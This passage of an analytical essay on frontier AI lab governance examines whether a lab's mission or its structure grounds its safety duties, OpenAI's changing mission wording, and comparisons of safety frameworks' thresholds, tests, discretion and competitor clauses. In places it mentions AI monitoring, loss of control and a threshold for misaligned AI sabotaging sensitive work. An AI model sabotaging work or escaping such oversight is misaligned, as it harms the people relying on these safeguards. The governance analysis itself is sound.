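| Symbolic offices | Managers overrule or bypass the safety office when obeying it would be expensive | Managers obey costly refusals |

Outsiders can already partly check the prediction about imitation. Safety frameworks have spread to twelve companies, which fits the theory. But some of those frameworks lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, so if companies are copying one another, more have copied the form of a framework than its content.

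A lab could test for institutional corruption by giving two groups of reviewers the same borderline results and telling only one group that a rival was launching the next week. If the groups reached similar verdicts over many such cases, the charge of corruption would look weak, at least for that source of pressure.

Refusal records are harder to interpret because labs release so few major models. An independent office with a 10% chance of rejecting each release would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A run of approvals might also mean that engineers fix problems early because they know the office would otherwise refuse. One costly refusal that managers obeyed would be much stronger evidence of independence.

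### From what labs do to what they owe

Even if all these predictions came true, they would only show how labs behave. Evidence that most labs ignore their frameworks wouldn't show that they have no obligations under them, just as a survey finding that most drivers speed wouldn't show that speeding is allowed.

This objection defeats the strongest form of the structure view, according to which the lab in the opening case must wait only to the extent that its procedures enable it to decide to wait and to act on that decision. On that view, Birch could escape the duty by abolishing its release panel, much as Alder could escape a duty based on its declared purpose by rewriting its mission. But a driver whose brakes have failed can't defend herself by saying that she was unable to stop, because she should have had them repaired before she set out.

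The driver's case suggests a weaker view that survives the objection. Under general ethics, a lab must not expose strangers to unreasonable risk. If the sociologists' predictions hold up, labs tend to release dangerous models when nobody has both the authority and the independence to stop them, so a lab must give somebody both before it trains a model that might need stopping. The duty of care still comes from general ethics, but the sociologists' predictions, if correct, change what a lab must do to meet it.

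Decoupling affects promises in a similar way. If Alder publishes a framework that its managers know the product team will ignore, the managers mislead everyone who relies on it, even before a model comes near a threshold.

If Birch has no working decision procedure yet, it may not be enough of a group agent to owe anybody anything. Its founders and directors would still individually owe care to the ventilator patient, and they can vote to create a release panel at their next board meeting.

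## What a vague mission does to the content of safety rules

A release panel needs standards to judge a model by. If a lab's purpose creates its safety duties, that purpose should help determine those standards, and labs with different purposes should have different rules. The missions labs have adopted make both of these implications hard to believe.

### Five missions

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation share a mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", wording that OpenAI (2026) used in its June policy agenda. Anthropic wants a safe transition through transformative AI. Google DeepMind has long described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the universe.

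An outsider could check some of these words more easily than others. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, so an economist could list a few hundred jobs and test a model on them. "Benefits" is much harder to check, because someone would have to decide what to compare the world with, how long to wait, and how to weigh a cured patient against a worker who lost her job. "Humanity" is no easier. If every person must gain, probably no technology has ever met the standard, but if people need to gain only on average, a lab could meet it while ruining millions of people.

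"Safely" is vague too, but people can agree on some failures, such as a model that helps an attacker shut down a power grid. "Responsibly" describes how a lab works, so an investigator could look for skipped tests and ignored warnings. Counting users is a fairly easy way to check Meta's "everyone", but it has nothing to do with safety. xAI's aim puts no limit on how the company may pursue it.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

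American nonprofits have to describe their mission or main activities on a public tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Willison points out that they have some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
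|---|---|
| 2016 | Aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, without needing a financial return; to help the world build safe AI; and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the passage about openness and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" from "humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and undertook to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
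| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with the current one-sentence mission |

OpenAI's tax returns confirm that it dropped "safely" from its mission. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission on the 2024 return, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring, omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return. It also omits "safe AI technology", which OpenAI had referred to since 2016. However, Gioino was wrong to report that "safely" itself had been in every earlier filing, as OpenAI used that word in the mission for only two years.

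OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained this edit. The closest explanation is from almost a year earlier, in OpenAI (2024), which describes how the company rephrased its mission when it took on investors in 2019. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to achieve the new mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Gioino quotes this passage as OpenAI's answer, but OpenAI published it before Altman signed the form, so it can't explain the edit.

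The dates suggest that OpenAI may simply have updated its tax return to match its other documents. The shorter mission was in the 2018 Charter, and by April 2025 it was also in the articles of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain quoted them. But OpenAI had not used one wording consistently. Its filing for 2020 quoted a partnership agreement in which the mission given to investors was to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". So for several years investors read a mission that included the word "safe", which the Charter's version left out.

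Ebrahim, the management professor who spotted the deletion, links it in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* to OpenAI's change into a business increasingly focused on profit. Gioino reports him as saying that the changes signal that OpenAI puts profits above safety. The edit alone is weak evidence for that. Later in the same return, OpenAI said it had set up its Safety and Security Committee because of the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". Six months before Altman signed the return, OpenAI had assured California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it remained committed to its founding principles.

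Ebrahim has a better argument about accountability. He thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to safety when neither the company's mission nor the Foundation's explicitly mentions it. The omission matters more since the restructuring, because the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain considers this requirement the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. The mission does include safety implicitly, since a disaster wouldn't benefit humanity, but directors must still decide how much risk of disaster to accept for the benefits.

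### One mission and two opposite decisions

Suppose a lab wants to benefit humanity and takes this to mean minimizing the total risk of disaster. Releasing its new model would add a 0.5% risk. If it holds the model back, there is a probability *q* that a rival will release a less careful system, which would add 2%. If the lab releases first, customers will choose its model and the rival will stay out of the market.

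Holding back therefore adds an expected risk of *q* × 2%. The lab does better by releasing when

*q* × 2% > 0.5%, which means *q* > 0.25.

One manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will release its system. That makes the risk of holding back 0.4%, so she thinks the lab should wait. Her colleague puts the chance at 30%, which makes the risk 0.6%, so he wants to release. They agree about the mission, the model and the danger of the rival's system, but they differ by ten percentage points on how likely the rival is to release, and neither of them can see the rival's plans.

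The other numbers are estimates too. If the rival's system would add a 1% risk, the lab should release only if *q* is above 0.5, but if it would add 4%, the threshold drops to 0.125. A mission to benefit humanity also gives the lab a reason to count benefits. If it decides that getting the model to patients early is worth as much as avoiding a 0.2% risk, the original threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The lab earns money by releasing, so it has a motive to choose estimates that favor release.

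The assumption that the rival will stay out is especially convenient. Suppose an early release would only reduce the rival's chance of releasing from 60% to 40%. The total risk would then be 0.5% plus 0.8%, or 1.3%, compared with 1.2% if the lab waited. Releasing early reduces the total risk only if it lowers the rival's chance of releasing by more than 25 percentage points. The rival may be making the same calculation, with itself as the careful lab. Then both may release, each to keep the other out, and the public would face the risks of both models.

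A strict duty of care does not require these estimates. It forbids the lab to impose a 0.5% risk of disaster on strangers, whatever its rivals do, so both managers would have to wait. But the lab must then sometimes accept a worse outcome. If *q* were 0.9, waiting would leave people facing an expected risk of 1.8% so that the lab could avoid imposing a risk of 0.5%. A defender of the duty can say that the rival would be responsible for its own release, and that the lab could use the time to warn governments or offer the rival its safeguards. If those efforts were hopeless, though, many people at risk would presumably prefer the lab to release.

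Applbaum's test allows for that preference, because a lower risk is a reason each person in danger could reasonably accept. This brings *q* back into the decision, but the lab now has to defend its estimate to people who gain nothing from the release, whereas under the mission alone it only has to convince itself. Labs can also put this reasoning into their frameworks through competitor clauses, which let them relax a safeguard because of what rivals have released or may release.

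### Different missions and similar frameworks

A defender of the purpose view could accept all this about single decisions and still claim that a lab's purpose fixes its general rules. If so, labs with different missions should have different frameworks. In December 2025, METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
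- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for testing
- arrangements for accountability
- provisions for updates

The table sets METR's findings for five labs beside their missions.

| Lab | Mission in brief | Elements present | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
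| Anthropic | A safe transition through transformative AI | 9 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI that benefits humanity | 9 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | 6 | Malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks; loss of control |

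Meta's framework had the same nine elements as Anthropic's, although only Anthropic's mission is about safety. Microsoft's and G42's frameworks also had all nine. xAI's is the exception, with no conditions for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities and no testing schedule. But xAI's mission, to understand the universe, gives it little reason to leave out a testing schedule. xAI also relied more on quantitative benchmarks than most of the companies, so having a broad mission didn't stop it from writing some unusually measurable rules.

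Some of the thresholds are also so similar that it would be hard to infer each company's mission from them. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model can meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold at that time was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees. Microsoft rates a model high-risk if it gives someone with a scientific or technical education meaningful help with a known threat.

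The best evidence for the purpose view is the risks that companies chose to cover, but a company's products and the abilities of its models seem to explain those choices at least as well as its mission does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all aim at very advanced AI, covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development. Cohere covered malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are closer to a business customer's everyday worries. However, Microsoft and Amazon also covered automated AI research, and Meta did not, even though Zuckerberg had made superintelligence its aim months earlier.

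### Why the frameworks look alike

METR's 2023 proposal is one obvious explanation for the similarity. METR's choice of shared elements also makes the frameworks look more alike. It had drawn up the list by August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so predictably those three later had every element. The other nine companies are a better test. Their frameworks range from four elements (Cohere) to nine (Meta, Microsoft and G42), and nothing in the companies' missions explains that spread.

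The Seoul commitments probably explain why many of the later frameworks exist, but they explain less well what those frameworks contain. Signatories had promised to set thresholds, yet METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Companies imitating one another would also fit these facts, but imitation is hard to distinguish from the use of a common template, because a company that copies Anthropic also copies whatever Anthropic took from METR.

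Many companies' lists of risks include biological weapons and cyberattacks because a capable model can help with both, whatever its maker hopes to achieve. These shared risks don't explain why companies organise their responses in the same way, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. The industry might instead have used licences or fixed limits on the size of a model.

Legal rules came too late to explain what the first frameworks contained. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both date from 2025, when the basic elements of these frameworks were already well established. Large developers in California must now describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European code agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. These rules may well make frameworks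 more alike from now on, including at companies whose missions don't mention safety.

So the common template and the shared risks explain most of the pattern, and purpose adds little. But METR's count records only whether an element is present, not how strict it is. Two labs could both have conditions for halting development, one of which would apply next month and the other almost never. A lab's purpose might still affect how strict its rules are, or whether it keeps them when they become burdensome.

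Changes within a single lab also suggest that safety rules don't closely follow the mission. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but none of its reasons was a new purpose. OpenAI's mission did change, yet a month after Altman signed a return that left safety out of the mission, METR still found all nine elements in OpenAI's framework. A month is a short time, but a company that matched its rules to its mission would have had at least some changes to make.

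### How labs write about ethics

Researchers have also studied the words labs use for evidence of their values. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI used terms such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers collected 424 articles from the company's website and reviewed 180 publications that its staff had written or co-written. They counted terms by year, used software to group related phrases, and read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

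The word "ethics" usually added little to the text. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained it or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. Such words were more common in publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%), and two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors. On the website in 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Phrases about benefiting humanity, the core of the mission, never appeared more than 18 times in a year.

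The yearly figures are raw counts, so they don't show how much of the rise in safety language came from OpenAI publishing more. The gap between the counts for different words is more reliable, because Wilfley and colleagues counted all the words in the same articles. OpenAI used "safe" and "safety" another 322 times in the first seven months of 2025, so it was still using the words often when it cut them from the mission in its tax return.

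Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI folded ethics into safety, at the expense of justice and other social concerns, and that their results identify "significant ethics washing". The first conclusion fits the counts fairly well. The second needs evidence about conduct, which they did not collect, and they leave comparing companies' statements with their practices to future research. The label is also an odd fit because ethics washing involves advertising one's ethics, and OpenAI seldom mentions ethics. A company can also take an ethical duty seriously, such as the duty not to endanger strangers, while calling it safety.

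A comparison across companies would be more useful here, because it could show whether labs with different missions describe their duties differently. Lee proposes one for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, an extended abstract published in September 2026. Language models would help label each sentence of the companies' governance documents by the values it mentions, who is responsible and how firm the wording is, and human readers would interpret the patterns. One aim is to find out whether the documents rank values clearly enough to guide a decision when those values conflict. The abstract gives no findings or number of documents, so it isn't yet evidence for or against the purpose view.

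### The case for a vague mission

A lab may have good reasons to keep its mission vague, one of which is that it expects to learn. OpenAI first thought progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers, but later decided that it needed far more computing power than donations could buy. It also writes that it learned from its first product how different safety in the real world was from what it had expected in the lab. A founder who had put detailed safety methods into the mission in 2015 would probably have chosen some bad ones. In its framework, as METR quotes it, Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they leave flexibility while people's understanding of these risks is still developing.

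A broad mission also lets people who disagree work together. An engineer who fears a catastrophe and a doctor who wants cheap medical advice for everyone can both support a mission to benefit humanity. If the mission were to hold back any model that added a 0.1% risk of disaster, the doctor might never join. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's language of safety and alignment encouraged technical teams, investors and partners to support the company, though they infer this and don't measure it.

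A mission as broad as OpenAI's, to benefit all of humanity, can fit very different terms for investors. In the partnership agreement quoted in its filing for 2020, OpenAI warned investors that the business had no duty to make profits for them, and that they would be wise to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation". By December 2024, OpenAI wanted much more capital and had concluded that investors would need conventional shares. It kept the goal of benefiting all of humanity but dropped the phrase about having no need to generate a financial return, which investors might have held against it.

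The argument from learning is a good reason to keep detailed methods out of a mission, but a poor reason to keep them out of a framework, which a lab can revise when it learns something. The argument about coalitions is a bigger problem for the purpose view. Kirby wanted a relatively clear purpose so that it could settle conflicts between an institution's members. If the engineer and the doctor can both accept a mission because each reads it differently, it won't settle a dispute between them about a release. They may not discover that they disagree until the panel has to agree on a figure for *q*.

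## How safety frameworks are written

Staff who interpret their lab's mission differently can still agree about a release if the lab has given them precise enough rules. In a complete safety framework, the lab lists the risks it will look for, sets a capability threshold for each, and chooses tests to find out whether a model has crossed one. It also specifies the safeguards such a model needs, names who decides whether to develop or release it, promises to report the results, and explains how it may amend the framework. One weak part can make the others ineffective. For example, even a strict safeguard is useless if the lab never runs the test that would trigger it.

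### The versions in force

The newest version of Anthropic's safety framework appears to be 3.4, the ninth since 2023, which took effect on 8 July 2026. METR quoted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in December 2025, and the company may have updated it since.

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and does not seem to have replaced it. Constantin described the planned changes as a rewrite, but OpenAI used milder language in its post of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that went beyond it, but gave no date. Two weeks later, when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it still linked to the 2025 version.

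OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. By the end of November, it had apparently not published a new version of the framework that included them.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it broke no promise, but it had to handle its most dangerous model under rules it had expected to improve by then.

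### Risks and thresholds

OpenAI tracks a risk if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, can measure the ability involved, and believes that AI makes the harm newly possible. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The $20 billion blackout in the Birch example would count as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands.

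OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and removed it from the framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle it through its terms of service instead. Google DeepMind's framework does cover harmful manipulation, so a model that was unusually good at swaying voters could trigger a review under DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

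- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being trusted with enough sensitive work that a misaligned AI system could plausibly sabotage it, with disastrous results later
- automating research in fields such as AI itself

None of them is for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 covered. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other concerns elsewhere.

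A threshold also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons compares the harm people could do using the model with the harm they could do without generative AI. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological weapons to the help available from tools in 2021. If the labs compared each model with the one before it, each release could seem to add little risk, even if ten releases together made an attack much easier.

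Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually detailed. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

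In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. This fits a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it also means Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing this part of the threshold.

### Tests and safeguards

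OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets scores in advance that suggest a model may be near a threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

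In 2024, Anthropic changed its safety policy to replace tests named in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. But specific requirements had helped Anthropic find its own mistakes. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

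OpenAI lists arguments that could show a model's safeguards protect against malicious users: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring catches them in time, or only trusted people have access. It adds that these examples are not a definitive checklist. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The blog AI Lab Watch replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

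OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how effective monitoring has to be, and this could make a large difference. If 200 people try to misuse a model, a system that catches 90% of them misses 20, while one that catches 99.9% would probably miss nobody. OpenAI could describe either system as monitoring.

Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It could do all of this without reaching the level of security it recommends.

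### Decisions, reports and amendments

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

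In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it removes material from the public version, it must say so, though its explanation may be very general. It must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers models over the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for major releases, but may summarise or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

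Anthropic needs its board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, to amend its policy, and it must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's leadership can amend its framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review that changes nothing may leave no public trace, so outsiders can't tell from the unchanged text whether the review happened.

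### A test for any clause

Someone reading a framework can ask five questions about any clause:

1. Who must do what?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. By when must they do it?
4. Whose evidence settles whether the trigger has occurred and the duty has been met?
5. What follows if they fail?

The table applies these questions to one clause from each lab. Anthropic's clause is about publishing a risk analysis of a model it uses internally, OpenAI's is about a model with Critical cyber abilities, and Google DeepMind's is its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

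| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks | OpenAI must halt further development | The clause sets a threshold but no action |
| On what trigger? | Anthropic determines that the model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly | A model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold | A model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
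| By when? | Within 30 days of that determination | No time limit for stopping; the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | None |
| On whose evidence? | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | None named |
| What follows from failure? | No set penalty; staff can report breaches, and outsiders review procedures about once a year | No set penalty; staff can raise concerns, which OpenAI investigates | None |

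These results aren't a ranking of the labs, because the clauses have different purposes. Google DeepMind's clause is a definition, and METR found safeguards and conditions for halting elsewhere in its framework. The clause is weakest as a trigger, because two careful experts could disagree about whether the added harm was severe enough.

Anthropic's clause sets a 30-day deadline, but the 30 days begin only when the company concludes that the risks are significantly greater, and people outside the company may not know that it has. If its experts debated the question for two months, the deadline would be two months later.

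OpenAI's clause uses the strongest verb, "halt", but it is unclear what must stop. "Further development" could mean work on that model or on every model with similar abilities. Read literally, the clause also lets OpenAI resume once it has specified the safeguards, even if it has not installed them. The framework requires safeguards during development, which partly closes this gap.

Astra shows why this wording matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. By 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many Astra workloads, while others that met its new security requirements continued. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold.

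The clause is loose enough to allow two readings. A critic could say that OpenAI had only partly halted. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that the threshold had been reached, and that when it did, on 1 September, its announcement also covered the required safeguards.

A version that outsiders could check might read:

> If OpenAI, or an outside evaluator it has named in advance, concludes that a model meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold or that this cannot be ruled out, OpenAI will stop training that model within 24 hours and announce the stop within three days. It will resume only after it has published its safeguards and the evaluator has publicly confirmed that they work. If it resumes earlier, it will publish the date and its reasons within three days, and will not release the model for 180 days.

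An outsider could compare the dates of the announcement, the confirmation and the release. The evaluator would need access to the model and the training logs, because otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would know whether training had continued. The 180-day penalty gives the company a reason to comply, though someone would still have to enforce it.

This version of the rule could stop useful work for weeks after a false alarm, and it would also interrupt training meant to make the model safer. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in August when it moved research into more secure systems, and an exception for such work would be sensible here too. The exception would need a limit, perhaps 1% of the computing power already used to train the model, because OpenAI could otherwise describe almost any training as alignment work.

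OpenAI already has an internal rule nearly this precise. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI published this rule in its August post, outside the framework.

### Discretion clauses

A discretion clause lets the lab decide whether, when or how a commitment applies. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in situations that its specific commitments don't cover. METR quotes xAI as describing procedures that it "may utilize".

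Labs have reasonable grounds for leaving themselves some choice. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific details of future tests and safeguards, and that the fixed lists of controls in its earlier versions proved too rigid. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. OpenAI points out that many of the safeguards on its list still need research. A lab that committed in 2023 to one particular test might now be running a test that gives the same result for every model.

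The objection is that safety rules are meant for times when a lab badly wants to release a model, and wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" leaves the decision to managers who are under pressure to release it. If the lab in the opening case promised only to strongly consider waiting, it could hold an hour's meeting and then release the model without breaking its promise.

The labs' reasons justify discretion over methods much better than discretion over whether to act. Birch might let its head of testing choose the best available simulation of a power grid, but forbid release until outside reviewers had accepted the results. It could then change its methods as it learned, but could not skip the test. Where Birch does need discretion over whether to act, it could commit to publishing its reasons before acting on them. Anthropic partly does this by requiring its Risk Reports to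 explain its decisions, but because the reports are published every few months, the explanation may come after the release.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets it relax a safeguard because of a rival, applies if another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. Fortune summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, and may then adjust its safeguards only if:

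- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim

A rumour about a rival's launch date would therefore not free the lab in the opening case. OpenAI included the clause on the grounds that a careless rival could raise the danger for everyone and so limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. It added the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

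That condition works fairly well between two labs with the same clause, because neither could justify dropping below the other. But both could still lower their safeguards toward those of a third lab with no such rule. Suppose Alder's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the third lab's stop 60%. The third condition alone would let Alder fall to 61%. The first condition should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI doesn't specify how large an increase in risk counts as meaningful. If five labs each added 0.2 percentage points of risk and each considered that too small to matter, together they would add a full point.

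In Anthropic's framework, by contrast, facts about competitors can create a commitment to delay a dangerous model. Anthropic has no general commitment to do so, having dropped its pledge to pause. If it has a significant lead, it has committed to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it believes the lead has gone. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

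None of these commitments covers a close rival with weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not have a significant lead and not every competitor would have strong measures. The two commitments to delay also apply only to models over the automated-research threshold, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger them by itself.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote in July 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

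But a competitor clause is most likely to excuse a lab from a safety rule when rivals tempt the lab to cut corners, which is when the rule is most useful. Anthropic's argument is also much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short delay. A lab that stopped until the whole industry was safe might never catch up, but one that waited three months to finish a safeguard would probably lose some customers and keep most of its influence.

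Anthropic makes it harder for itself to use competitors as an excuse without saying so. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation.

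### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, is the most detailed comparison of these texts. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

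Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 75% |
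| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column matters more than the low medians. A company could score three times the median just by copying its peers, whereas a new industry might well score low against standards that older ones developed over decades. The gap is widest in governance, where labs can borrow methods such as internal audit from other industries without waiting for new research, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

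The researchers found three persistent weaknesses in the frameworks' content. Most companies had almost no process for finding risks they had not already listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control over AI systems, companies typically described research they hoped to do and few safeguards they could already apply.

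The scores measure written frameworks, and a lab may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests. The researchers mainly recorded whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it had dealt with a third of the danger.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, so that score applies to an earlier version. The new Risk Reports and outside reviews might raise its score, while its looser descriptions of future safeguards might lower it. OpenAI's version 2 predates the study and still seems to be in force. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may also have changed their texts enough by summer 2026 to make their scores out of date.

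### Wording for learning and wording for accountability

SaferAI's researchers conclude that the current frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account. The two uses call for different wording. A team that is still learning needs to be able to change a bad test quickly and aim for goals it may miss, while a regulator or journalist needs a fixed duty, a date and evidence they can see.

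For example, Birch could write, "We will improve our simulated power grid as we learn how real attacks work." This would help guide its testers, but nobody could show that Birch had broken it. To make itself accountable, Birch could add, "By 1 March, the head of testing will publish the results of 1,000 simulated attacks, and an outside reviewer will confirm them." If 1 March passed without a report, anyone could see that Birch had failed. But if Birch wrote all its research goals this way, its staff might set only goals they were sure to meet.

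Anthropic combines firm commitments and looser goals in one policy. It words many of its reporting and governance duties as firm commitments, and it promises to grade its progress openly on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. This is sensible as long as Anthropic doesn't move its most important commitments into the list of goals.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit with legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers how OpenAI reports incidents, allocates responsibility and approves changes, which outsiders need to know to hold the company to account. Having a separate document could leave OpenAI's researchers freer to revise their methods, but the company would still have to make sure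 that its promises in one document matched its practices under the other.

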